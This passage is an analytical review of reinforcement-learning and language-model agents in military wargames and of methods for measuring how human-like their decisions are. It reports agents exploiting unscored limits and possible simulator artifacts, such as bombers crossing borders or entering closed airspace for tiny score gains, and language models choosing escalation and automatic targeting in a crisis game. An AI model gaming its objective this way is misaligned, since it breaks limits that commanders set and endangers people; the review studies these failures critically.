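In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other using only guns. *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*, by Host (2020), reports that the winning program then beat a US Air Force pilot 5–0. *AI Versus Ace* says that Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, trained the program by reinforcement learning.

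The program became known for head-on attacks. It turned straight towards its opponent, fired, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Pilots in training normally have to stay at least 500 feet apart and may not fly directly at each other. These rules prevent accidents, but they are also useful in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

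The program used head-on attacks, which training rules forbid, but those attacks don't account for its whole 5–0 win over the pilot. The Center for Public Integrity describes them as the program's way of beating other programs, which it shot down 213 times for 16 losses. The pilot, whose call sign was Banger, had watched those rounds and prepared evasive manoeuvres. He survived longer but lost all five fights without firing a shot. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) describes one of those fights, in which the program got behind him, a standard dogfighting tactic, and shot him down from just under 3,000 feet.

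The program also had perfect information about the fight, while Banger flew with a virtual-reality headset and a joystick. In Sandboxx's *AI wins flawless victory against human fighter pilot in DARPA dogfight*, a Heron representative said the set-up had put the pilot at a disadvantage. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the trials for DARPA, said the program might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact", in which case its victory was partly due to a quirk of the simulator.

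The air-strike study isolates the effect of a missing rule much better. Bagci and colleagues left closed airspace out of the score, so the agent without limits had no reason to avoid it. That agent broke a limit in 1,325 of 3,000 test missions, including 1,000 in which it entered closed airspace. In the North Fell scenario, where a border lies to the left of the direct route, it recommended crossing the border in every training run, and its aircraft crossed it in all 600 tests.

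The agent gained very little by crossing the border. Another agent that the researchers barred from cross-border routes scored only about 0.035 points lower, on a score of roughly 0.70. No competent planner would violate a border for a 5 per cent better score, but the agent would have done it for any gain. A large departure from human practice is therefore poor evidence that the agent has found something valuable.

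### Conventions from self-play

An agent that trains only with copies of itself can develop habits that nobody else shares, because it doesn't have to adapt to human habits as it would if it trained with people or with records of their play.

Suppose one copy of a policy commands infantry attacking a trench while another commands the guns firing over their heads. The guns must stop at the right moment, which the infantry can signal by halting or by starting to run. Either signal works if both copies use it. If the infantry signals by halting with probability $p$, the guns stop in time with probability $p$ when the second copy waits for a halt, and $1 - p$ when it waits for a run.

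If $p$ starts at 0.52, the guns get slightly more reward for waiting for a halt, so training makes them more likely to wait. The infantry then gets more reward for halting, and $p$ rises towards 1. If $p$ starts at 0.48, the pair learns the opposite signal. Both pairs would score perfectly in training, but if the first battery supported a human company that signals by running, its guns would still be firing when the soldiers reached the trench.

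For battles, this is mostly an inference from how self-play works, but the air-strike agents do show that the choice between equally good strategies can be arbitrary. In Long Reach, a long-distance bombing scenario, the agent without limits sent its bombers down the second corridor from the right after one training run and down the leftmost corridor after the other two. The average scores were 0.716, 0.711 and 0.699. These agents did not train by self-play and had no partner to coordinate with, so their arbitrary choices were not conventions.

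An agent's unfamiliar habits do less harm against an enemy than among partners. In a two-sided game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that no opponent can exploit is safe against everyone, including people the agent has never played against. That helps explain how the Generals.io agent could train only against itself and still beat the top-rated human players. The guarantee doesn't extend to cooperation, because an artificial commander that gives orders to human subordinates, or fights beside human-led units, needs them to understand what it is doing.

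### Errors, value differences and discoveries

These causes call for different responses. Some departures are errors that designers should fix. Others reflect different values, and a commander has to decide which values should apply. A few may be discoveries worth keeping. Designers and commanders can't tell which kind a departure is from how strange the strategy looks, but a few tests can help.

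Tanks crossing impassable terrain and flights through closed airspace are errors, since nobody would defend either after seeing it. Designers can look for errors by running the strategy in a corrected or different simulator and seeing whether its advantage disappears. They can also add any missing rule and measure how much performance drops, as in the North Fell comparison.

Repeating the training is another useful check. One of an agent's three training runs on Basin Ridge produced a plan that lost aircraft in 192 of 200 tests. The other two found a plan that scored about 0.71 and broke no limit in any of its tests. The first plan was therefore worse under the agent's own scoring rule, although it looks like the result of valuing crews too little. It could be rejected without deciding how much weight crew losses should have.

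A difference in values remains even when the simulator is accurate and training succeeds. It depends on the penalties in the reward function, so designers can calculate the penalty at which the preferred decision changes. In AGAMOTTO, if movement is again left out, the victory that loses nine soldiers is worth $9.5 - 9p$, where $p$ is the number of points deducted per soldier lost. It scores higher than doing nothing as long as $p$ is below about 1.06, roughly twice Corbett's penalty. More training can't determine whether $p$ should be 0.50 or 1.50. Someone with authority over the mission has to choose, ideally after seeing the plan that each penalty produces.

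The discount factor can cause an error or expose a tradeoff. If designers chose it only to make training run smoothly, and it makes the agent attack piecemeal, the piecemeal attack is an error. But if the choice is between attacking now with heavier losses and attacking after dark with lighter ones, the commander should decide.

A discovery should hold up in a better simulator, under all the rules, over a reasonable range of prices, and against an enemy who adapts to it. The safe Basin Ridge plan is a candidate discovery. The aircraft fly 100 metres above the ground along the leftmost lane and release glide bombs without first attacking the air defences. A fixed rule that Bagci and colleagues label "Doctrinal" attacks the defences first, and it lost aircraft in 194 of 200 tests. They stress that the label doesn't refer to any force's doctrine, and they wrote the rule for earlier scenarios,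 so the comparison is weak evidence about real officers. Flying low to hide from radar is a very old idea, but leaving the defences alone until the strike is more surprising.

However, the plan is fragile. Another agent flew low along two other lanes and lost aircraft in 39 and 153 of its 200 tests. A plan that works along one lane at one height may work because of a real gap in the defences or because of how this wargame models radar and hills. Bagci and colleagues used only one simulator, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

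The head-on gun attack could belong in any of the three groups. If the simulator left out the danger from wreckage, the attack is an error. If the simulator included it, accepting the remaining risk is a question of values, and the answer may depend on whether anyone is in the cockpit. Peter Singer of the think tank New America suggested to the Center for Public Integrity that aircraft flown by AI could absorb enemy fire to protect human pilots. A commander might well keep the tactic for an aircraft built for that purpose.

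## How can resemblance be measured from records of play?

Park and colleagues compared their agent's plan with an expert's by watching videos. This works for two plans but is impractical for thousands of battles, and two viewers may disagree about what they saw. A simulator can log every situation, order and loss, so researchers can calculate how closely an agent's play resembles people's. There are several ways to calculate this, and their results can conflict.

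### One decision at the bridge

Suppose many officers have each commanded Blue in the bridge battle. When the scouts report back, 50 per cent of the officers send the main force round the flank, 30 per cent attack frontally and 20 per cent wait. Over many runs from the same moment, the agent flanks 60 per cent of the time, attacks frontally 10 per cent and waits 30 per cent.

The simplest measure is how often they agree. A randomly chosen officer and a single run of the agent make the same choice with probability

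$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.39$$

Two randomly chosen officers agree $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$ of the time, so the agent, with an agreement rate of 39 per cent, agrees with officers slightly more often than they agree with each other. A match rate should therefore be compared with the rate at which people agree with each other, and it means little until someone has measured that rate.

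The 39 per cent also hides a real difference, because the agent attacks frontally only a third as often as the officers do. Kullback–Leibler divergence can detect this. If humans choose option $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the agent chooses it with probability $q_i$, the divergence from human to agent is

$$D_{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows when the agent rarely does things that people often do. Here it is

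$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} \approx 0.16 \text{ nats}$$

(A nat is the unit that comes from using natural logarithms.) Almost all of the problem is in the middle term, the frontal attack.

An agent that always flanks matches officers 50 per cent of the time, the best any agent can do at this decision. But its divergence is infinite, because it never chooses what the other half of the officers choose. An agent that copied the officers' frequencies exactly would have zero divergence and the lowest match rate of the three.

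| Agent | Agreement with a random officer | Divergence from human to agent |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the officers' frequencies | 38% | 0 |
| Flanks 60%, attacks 10%, waits 30% | 39% | 0.16 nats |
| Always flanks | 50% | infinite |

A researcher who picked the agent with the best match rate would pick the one that behaves least like a group of officers.

Published "accuracy" figures can hide this too. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026), a study of chess models, distinguishes top-move accuracy, which is how often a model's most likely move is the human's, from expected accuracy, which is the probability the model gives to the human's move. Flanking is the most likely choice for all three agents here, so each has a top-move accuracy of 50 per cent. Their expected accuracies are the agreement rates in the table.

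Divergence can also be small when an agent occasionally does something no human would do. The agent in the earlier example behaves like an officer nineteen times out of twenty and on the twentieth sends thirty scouts up the road as bait. If it otherwise copies the officers' frequencies exactly, its divergence from human to agent is only $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$ nats, less than a third of the figure for the harmless agent that attacks frontally too rarely. The formula weights each option by how often humans choose it, so an atrocity that no human would order gets no weight of its own. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives the divergence from agent to human, which is infinite for the bait-sending agent. Researchers should report both directions and also examine what the unusual action was.

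Infinite values can also come from bad luck. If researchers estimate the agent's frequencies from 20 runs, there is a 12 per cent chance that it never attacks frontally in any of them, and its estimated divergence is then infinite. One remedy is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two, $m = \frac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

$$JSD(p \parallel q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(p \parallel m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(q \parallel m)$$

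With base-2 logarithms, the measure always lies between 0 and 1. It is about 0.05 for the agent that mixes its choices and 0.31 for the one that always flanks.

### Chess and the Maia models

Researchers have measured human likeness most thoroughly in chess. Most of the problems with measuring it also arise in battles, but the percentages from chess don't transfer, because a chess player sees the whole board and has perhaps twenty or more legal moves.

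In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) defined the task that later work has followed, which is to predict the move a person played from a given position in a real game. They trained nine versions of a model called Maia, each on 12 million online games by players in one narrow band of skill. The bands ranged from 1100 to 1900 on a site where the average rating was about 1500. For comparison, they tested Stockfish, which searches ahead using hand-written rules for judging positions, and Leela, which learned by playing against itself. Leela is the closest chess equivalent to the battle agents in the TigerClaw experiments.

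At their best, selected Maia models matched 50.8 to 52.9 per cent of human moves, each when tested on players near the level it was trained on. Leela never exceeded 46 per cent, and Stockfish ranged from 33 to 41 per cent. Leela learned without human examples, yet at least its strongest version chose the human's move nearly half the time.

That agreement depends partly on the positions tested. All the models did better where one move was clearly best, such as recapturing a piece. A battle agent would likewise match human choices by crossing a river at the only bridge. A match rate is a better measure of resemblance if researchers calculate it separately for decisions where competent people disagree.

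Weakening a chess engine did not make it play more like a human. Among versions of Leela saved early in its training, the weakest never matched more than 26.3 per cent of the moves made by human players at any skill level. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish could search made it easier to beat, but did not make its moves more typical of weak players. An army that wants a human-like opponent for trainees probably can't get one by weakening a superhuman agent.

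Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the separate models with a single one that takes both players' ratings into account. Their results show how accuracy varied with the skill of the people whose moves the models were predicting:

| Model | Skilled players | Advanced players | Masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, deepest search tested | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
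| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Leela matched masters more often than it matched weaker players, probably because strong players and strong programs both find good moves. An agent can therefore seem more human-like simply because researchers compared it with better humans. The 1100-level Maia matched weaker players more often than it matched masters, and it matched masters less often than Leela did.

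Tang and colleagues also report perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns higher probabilities to the moves humans made. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely moves. Maia-2 reduced the average from 4.67 to 4.07. At the bridge, an agent that copied the officers' frequencies exactly would have a perplexity of 2.8. No agent could score lower without more information about each officer, so this minimum is another measure of how much the officers disagreed.

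Accuracy has since improved slowly. The model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) matched 55.7 per cent of human moves on a test where the original Maia models matched 51.6 per cent. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues reached 57.1 per cent on the same test with Maia-3. They think accuracy levels off at around 50 per cent for weak and intermediate players, however good the model, because those players are inconsistent. Maia-3 improved most on very strong players, by up to 5 percentage points over the best earlier model that did not search ahead.

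The model in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) narrowly beat Maia-3 under Maia-3's own test conditions, with an accuracy of 57.88 per cent to 57.46 per cent. The paper's more useful result concerns mistakes, and comes from comparing two otherwise nearly identical models, only one of which could see the players' clocks. The model with the clock matched 56.19 per cent of moves and the one without matched 55.46 per cent, so they differ little on accuracy alone.

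The two models behaved quite differently when players were short of time. Humans made a serious mistake in 11.6 per cent of positions where they had less than 5 per cent of their starting time left. The model with the clock did so in 11.4 per cent of these positions, and the model without it in 9.5 per cent. When the researchers gave the model with the clock a false reading that showed plenty of time, its rate on the same boards fell to 9.0 per cent. Humans took 1.2 seconds per move in these positions, while the model with the clock predicted 1.3 seconds and the model without it predicted 3.1.

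The battle agents described so far, including those of Goecks and colleagues, have no equivalent of a player running out of time. If one of them matched rested officers well, we would still know little about whether it matched officers on the third night of an operation.

Chess researchers have also tried to measure the style of individual players. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading players, including Fischer and Kasparov, and compared the kinds of changes each player and model tended to make to the board. They compressed each change to a point on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into a 15-by-15 grid and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the player's and the model's distributions over the grid.

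Adding a search for good moves made the models much less like the players when measured by the share of matching moves, which fell from 45.5 to 26.3 per cent. But the models became more like the players when measured by average divergence, which fell from 0.141 to 0.101.

A good yardstick for the second result is each player's divergence from his own other games, which averaged 0.046 and never exceeded 0.069. No two different players were closer than 0.101. The models with search were about as far from the players they imitated as the two most similar players were from each other. Even this may overstate the resemblance. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that the search and the compression may have smoothed out differences without capturing style.

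### Routes and positions

A battle also leaves tracks on a map, and researchers can compare those without sorting orders into categories. One method, dynamic time warping, pairs up the points of two tracks in order. Either track may pause while the other catches up, and the method finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. If the tracks are $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and $d$ is the distance between two points, then the smallest total up to points $i$ and $j$ is

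$$D(i,j) = d(x_i, y_j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

and the final score is $D(m,n)$.

*General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (2019) found that a version of this measure agreed substantially better than rival measures with how people ranked the similarity of routes through buildings. For battles, the measure's tolerance of pauses is a weakness. If the officer's tanks take the woodland track at noon and the agent's tanks wait three hours before following the same route, the score is close to zero, a near-perfect match. Yet those three hours might decide the battle, because Blue has to take the bridge by nightfall.

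Another method, the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance, ignores the order of movements. It treats the time spent in each place as a pile of earth and calculates the least work needed to reshape one set of piles into the other. Suppose the officer's tanks spend 60 per cent of the battle in the wood and 40 per cent at a firing position 500 metres away, while the agent's spend 80 and 20 per cent. Matching the two patterns means moving 20 per cent of the time across 500 metres, so the distance is $0.2 \times 500 = 100$ metres. It would still be 100 metres if the agent's tanks started at the firing position and retreated into the wood. *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) chose time warping over such distances because the order of an animal's movements mattered.

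Both methods depend on how the researchers define distance. Two tracks on opposite banks of a river may be only 50 metres apart in a straight line, although one force has crossed the river and the other has not.

Both methods also need human tracks for comparison. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, used them on agents controlling a simulated robot hand. They had 25 human demonstrations per task and set aside a tenth, or two or three, for testing. Opening a door varies much less than attacking a bridge, but two or three demonstrations still can't show the normal range.

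### Style statistics

Researchers can also summarise how each side fought. Three obvious statistics for a battle are:

- *Force ratio at contact:* Blue's strength within range divided by Red's when the shooting starts.
- *Tempo:* how often a commander gives new orders, or how far her units advance per hour.
- *Loss exchange:* enemy losses divided by friendly losses.

Such statistics are easy to compute and don't require two commanders to face exactly the same situation. Black and Darken can replay battles between agents in the Atlatl simulation, so they could get them from their existing experiments.

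The loss exchange ratio in the OpSim casualty figures is about 1.4 for the doctrinal commander and 21 for the learning agent, but nobody measured how much it varies among officers.

The best example of style statistics comes from Counter-Strike, a team shooting game. In *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players*, Durst, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a program on 123 hours of professional play, using imitation rather than reinforcement learning. They compared it with their own scripted program and the game's standard computer players over 1,430 rounds on one map, with at most seven players. The table gives the earth mover's distance from human play, in units that differ from row to row. Lower numbers mean closer resemblance.

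| What they compared | Imitation-trained | Scripted | Standard game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions on the map | 8.2 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
| Positions when scoring kills | 6.7 | 15.4 | 16.4 |
| How long players survived | 4.9 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Shots per kill | 2.1 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The standard players were furthest from humans in where they went and where they fought, and people who watched unlabelled videos ranked them the least human. Yet they matched human survival times best by far, so a researcher who measured only survival would have judged them the most human-like.

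Durst and colleagues also counted tactics. Using expert names for the parts of the map, they defined flanking as two attackers occupying particular pairs of areas at the same time. The imitation-trained program's flanking counts typically differed from human counts by 27 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the scripted program and 58 per cent for the standard one. The same approach could work for a battle, but someone would have to label the ground on every new map.

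### Experts and language models in a crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), the largest direct comparison between military or security experts and machines in a wargame, tested the language models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It is therefore evidence about how to compare decisions in a wargame, but not about the strategies of reinforcement learning agents.

The researchers recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government and academia, and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. The teams set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon in the first move, and in the second they responded after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Across both moves they could choose any of 21 actions. Each model simulated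 whole teams in the same crisis, playing 80 games in each set-up.

The researchers compared how often the humans and the models chose each action. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 of the 21 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. By this measure, GPT-3.5 was the most human-like. But two rates can differ without the difference being statistically significant, especially with only 48 human teams.

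The count also weights all actions equally, so firing on Chinese vessels counts as much as increasing defence production. GPT-3.5, which matched the humans on the most actions, was more likely than the other two models to fire on the vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. All three models were more likely than the humans to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the weapon to select targets automatically.

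Lamparth and colleagues found another difference when they looked at both moves together. They classified actions as aggressive or de-escalatory and calculated how likely a team was to be aggressive in the second move, given what it did in the first.

| Players | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
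| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

Human teams that started cautiously were more likely to stay cautious than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o were, and GPT-4 was closest to the human teams. The models rank differently when compared on the 21 actions.

The models also did not reproduce differences between people. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the models' choices. The members rarely disagreed in the simulated discussions.

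Averages can also hide how individual officers behave in a battle. The 50 per cent of officers who flank at the bridge might be the same people every time, or every officer might flank half the time. Over three such decisions, half the officers would flank every time in the first case, but only $0.5^3 = 12.5$ per cent would in the second, if their choices were independent. An agent that chooses independently at each decision could match the officers' frequencies and still fight unlike any one of them. To detect this, researchers have to follow the same commander through a whole battle.

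### Why wargames are harder to measure

The most basic obstacle is a shortage of recorded games. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had 12 million games for each level of skill, while the StarCraft II version of TigerClaw had ten battles, all played by one person. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) writes that good designers generally treat professional wargames as expensive, one-time research projects. They care more about how players reached their decisions than about who won. Sponsors may learn a great deal from such a game, yet it may add very little to a database of comparable decisions.

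Small samples make match rates imprecise. If the true rate is near 50 per cent, 48 independent decisions give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 9,600 decisions. The chess models compared above often differ by only a few points, and existing records are too small to rank battle agents that close together.

Chess researchers have partly solved this problem for individual players. *Matilda* (2026) reports that adapting a model to one person once took at least 5,000 games, while a later method needs about 20. But the later method starts from a model of chess players in general, which wargaming doesn't have, and from the records of other players with thousands of games each.

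Battles also offer far more choices. In OpSim each unit had twelve basic actions, so ten units could receive $12^{10}$, or about 62 billion, different sets of orders. If two officers had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing on each unit's order, independently of the other units, they would agree on all ten orders only 11 per cent of the time, although their plans might be almost the same.

Researchers can group orders into broad categories, as in the bridge example, but the result depends on the categories they choose. Suppose the officers who flank divide equally between left and right. Counting left and right as different choices does not change what anyone did, but it lowers the agreement between two officers from 38 to 25.5 per cent. If the agent flanks only to the left, its divergence also rises, from 0.16 nats to infinity.

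Chance also makes comparable situations rare. Goodman and colleagues point out that a single decision to attack in a wargame can lead to many different positions, depending on random damage and whether the troops' morale holds. Two officers who give identical orders may therefore soon face different positions.

Move-matching is also poorly suited to comparing plans, because it usually puts the model in positions that humans reached and compares only the next move. If an agent matches an officer's decisions half the time, and each match is independent, it has about a 0.1 per cent chance of matching ten in a row. After the first mismatch, it may be in a position that no officer ever reached, in which case there is no human choice to compare with its next one. The records may also omit the reason for an order. An officer who held a tank company back for two hours may have been deliberately keeping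 it in reserve, or may not have noticed that it was free.

Conformity to doctrine is even harder to score, because doctrine consists mostly of principles rather than specific moves. Researchers could measure the principle of mass by calculating the force ratio at the decisive point, but they would first have to decide where that point is, which is one of the commander's main jobs. If they chose the wrong place, an agent that concentrated all its tanks there could still get an excellent score for mass. Using a scripted commander as the standard avoids that choice, but it measures resemblance to the people who wrote the script.

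Some of the missing data would be fairly easy to collect. Researchers could freeze a simulated battle at 200 moments and ask 50 officers what they would order at each. The 10,000 answers would show directly how much officers disagree about the same situation. The margin of error would be wider than for 10,000 independent decisions, because each officer's answers would tend to be correlated. The exercise would also reveal little about how officers carry a plan through a battle. To study that, researchers would need each officer to play the battle to the end several times.

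## How do officers judge plans made by machines?

Statistical measures of how closely an agent's play resembles a person's need many recorded decisions, which few wargames supply. Researchers can instead show officers the agent's play. Some have asked them whether a person or a machine was in command, and others whether the plan was good. An officer who can't tell that a machine made a plan may still think the plan is bad.

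### Guessing who is in command

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Military researchers have adapted the test to computer-generated forces, which are simulated units controlled by software. An officer watches or fights one of these forces and guesses whether a person is commanding it.

Turing's test has a well-known weakness. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that people sometimes behave unintelligently and that intelligent behaviour is not always human-like. A simulated lieutenant who panicked, for example, might convince any judge that he was human.

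Designers want simulated forces to be both doctrinally accurate and plausibly human. Petty (2003), in *Benefits and Consequences of Automated Learning in Computer Generated Forces Systems*, treats doctrinal behaviour as a subset of plausibly human behaviour, which is a subset of everything a simulated force could do. A force that learns may pick up new behaviour that is still doctrinal, behaviour that breaks doctrine but still looks human, or behaviour that no human would plausibly show, which he calls "Martian". A Turing test can detect only Martian behaviour, so it misses behaviour that breaks doctrine but looks human.

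Martian behaviour can also be effective. Petty describes a learning algorithm that won a space-battle tournament by designing a fleet quite unlike any that people had produced.

Judges also make the opposite mistake. *Validation of Human Behavior Representations* (Harmon, Hoffman and colleagues, 2002) reports that experts have often called a simulated person's odd behaviour distinctly "human" when a programming error had caused it. Petty once trained a simulated robot to explore hostile terrain, and it learned to survive by staying as still as the rules allowed. An observer who didn't know its mission could easily have mistaken this for a soldier's prudence.

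AlphaWar is the best-known wargame agent said to have passed a Turing test. The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained it with supervised learning and self-play. Yin, Zhao and colleagues write in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (2023) that it passed in 2020 while playing against professional-level players. Chen writes in *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* that some of the strategists who failed to identify it as a machine had played many rounds with or against it.

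This is direct evidence about an agent trained partly by reinforcement learning, but it is hard to weigh because Yin and colleagues report the result in one sentence, without the number of judges, the number of games or the share of wrong guesses. Those numbers matter because a small Turing test is easy to pass. Suppose ten officers each watch two battles, one commanded by a person and one by an agent, and say which is which. At least nine would have to be right before a standard statistical test could rule out guessing. If each officer could spot the agent 70 per cent of the time, fewer than nine would be right in about 85 per cent of such trials, and the developers could then report that officers had failed to tell the machine from a human.

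AlphaWar may also resemble people partly because it copies them. According to Chen, it learns from military strategists as well as from playing itself, so its result is weak evidence of how an agent trained on reward alone would behave.

Players and experts also compared AlphaWar with the top-ranked human in a test tournament, scoring its use of weapons, use of terrain, coordination of units, cleverness of strategy and speed of reaction. Chen reports that it trailed the best humans in coordination and use of weapons. So people who were asked about skill could see weaknesses in an agent that had reportedly passed for human.

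*Quantification of Game AI Performance for Junior Leadership Training* combined a "group Turing test" of infantry sections with measurements of how the sections performed. People controlled every soldier in some sections, only the leader in others, and nobody in the rest. In measured performance, the sections where only the leader was human were generally closer to the all-human sections than to the all-computer ones. The leader's orders seem to have made more difference than the soldiers' movements, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to study artificial commanders using crudely simulated soldiers.

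### How reliable are expert ratings?

Asking officers to rate behaviour avoids the guessing game, but it assumes that they rate consistently. *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models* (Goerger, McGinnis and Darken, 2004) tested that assumption with 182 junior infantry officers at Fort Benning, Georgia. The officers watched simulated soldiers attack and defend a model of the base's training village, then filled in checklists adapted from the ones the Army uses to grade real platoons and squads.

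The officers disagreed widely, and the form they filled in affected their verdicts. Some could answer only "go" or "no-go", while others used a five-point or seven-point scale. Goerger and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, where anything below 0.5 was a failure. For the soldiers' individual skills, the two go/no-go groups averaged 0.82 and 0.92. The four groups with graded scales averaged between 0.48 and 0.67, so one of them failed the soldiers.

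Part of that gap comes from how the two forms are scored. An officer who thinks a soldier barely adequate has to give a full 1 on the go/no-go form but might give 0.6 on a graded one. Even so, a developer who wanted a simulation to pass could have improved its chances simply by choosing which form the officers used.

Goerger and colleagues also found that 97 of the officers, or 53 per cent, showed at least one of four rating biases. The most common, found in 30 per cent of officers, was giving an overall rating that did not follow from their own ratings of the parts. Another 16 per cent formed an early opinion and kept it regardless of what they saw later. The true share of biased officers is probably lower, because the count includes officers who left at least a fifth of the questions without a definite answer. One of them answered only 16 of 159 questions because he thought the simulation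 showed too little to judge, which seems reasonable.

The researchers told some officers that they were watching a record of real soldiers and others that they were watching a simulation. This made no significant difference to how many showed bias. That result is mildly reassuring for anyone who asks officers to rate machines, but these officers were grading soldiers' drills, and a commander's plan leaves more room for prejudice.

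### Dutch instructors and simulated fighters

In the most careful study of this kind, the doctoral thesis *Calculated Moves*, Toubman (2020) asked whether machine-made opponents were good enough for training Dutch F-16 pilots. He compared them with four sets of opponents that professionals had written by hand. Each set controlled four Red aircraft.

Toubman's agents learned by dynamic scripting, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program starts with a set of rules and gives more weight to those that lead to wins. Toubman took the rules from the hand-written opponents and added variants, such as a turn to the left where the original turned right. Red earned 1 point for defeating Blue and 0 otherwise. Each Red team learned over 80 simulated fights, far fewer than the OpSim agent's 212,000 battles.

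In early tests, the learned opponents sometimes switched back and forth between attacking and defending. This happened when a Red aircraft was attacking one Blue aircraft while under attack from another. Toubman thought this might work quite well against other programs, but he called it "very unhumanlike and therefore unacceptable" for training people. Before the instructors saw the opponents, he changed the algorithm so that each aircraft had to stay in one state, such as attacking, until a set condition moved it to another.

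Sixteen serving F-16 pilots and one former pilot then flew against both kinds of opponent in a simulator, without knowing which was which. Five weapons instructors, who also didn't know, watched recordings of the fights. Each was assigned ten recordings and rated Red's behaviour from 1 to 5 on nine items.

Toubman wanted to show that the two kinds of opponent were alike. An ordinary significance test can't do that, because a small sample can hide a real difference, which is also the trouble with small Turing tests. He used an equivalence test instead, which requires a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that would still count as negligible. If $\mu_H$ and $\mu_M$ are the true average ratings of the hand-written and machine-made opponents, the test asks whether the data support

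$$-\delta < \mu_H - \mu_M < \delta$$

To show equivalence, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference must fit entirely inside the margin. For intelligence, the interval ran from −0.45 to 0.25 and the margin was 0.68, so the opponents counted as equivalent. Fewer ratings would have widened the interval and made the test harder to pass.

The machine-made opponents were equivalent on six of the nine items. The table shows three of those and the three that failed.

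| What the instructors rated | Hand-written | Machine-made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red's intelligence | 2.86 | 2.96 | Equivalent |
| How far Red tested the pilots' skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | Equivalent |
| Realism of Red's flying | 3.82 | 3.70 | Equivalent |
| How often Red came close enough to matter | 3.18 | 3.92 | Different |
| How often Red reacted to the reach of Blue's weapons | 2.75 | 3.33 | Different |
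| How often Red threatened Blue as Blue fired | 2.26 | 2.71 | Undecided |

Toubman sees the two clear differences as a good sign because they suggest that the machine-made opponents were more challenging. He concludes that the models are "to a moderate extent" valid for training.

That seems fair, and the evidence for a stronger claim is weak. The margins for treating a difference as negligible ranged from 0.59 to 1 point on a five-point scale. For intelligence, the margin was nearly as large as the typical spread of individual ratings, so a noticeable difference could have counted as negligible. The test also treats the ratings as independent, although they came from only five people watching 16 recordings. The instructors agreed moderately well, with a reliability score of 0.65 out of 1. Several said they could not judge the realism of the flying or found the question unclear.

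The standard of comparison was also modest. Toubman compared machine-made scripts with hand-written ones, and the instructors on average rated both slightly below the midpoint for intelligence. Equivalence here means that the learned opponents were about as believable as those already in use, which may be noticeably less believable than a human pilot. Because the program built its tactics from human rules, it was also less able to produce strange ones than an agent that learns from scratch.

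### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Toubman's instructors judged how opponents fought. In 2025 the US Air Force compared plans directly, in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies built planning tools in about two weeks, and the Air Force tested them with its own battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The published accounts don't describe the tools as reinforcement learning, so the experiments are evidence about how officers judge machine-made plans, not about strategies learned from reward.

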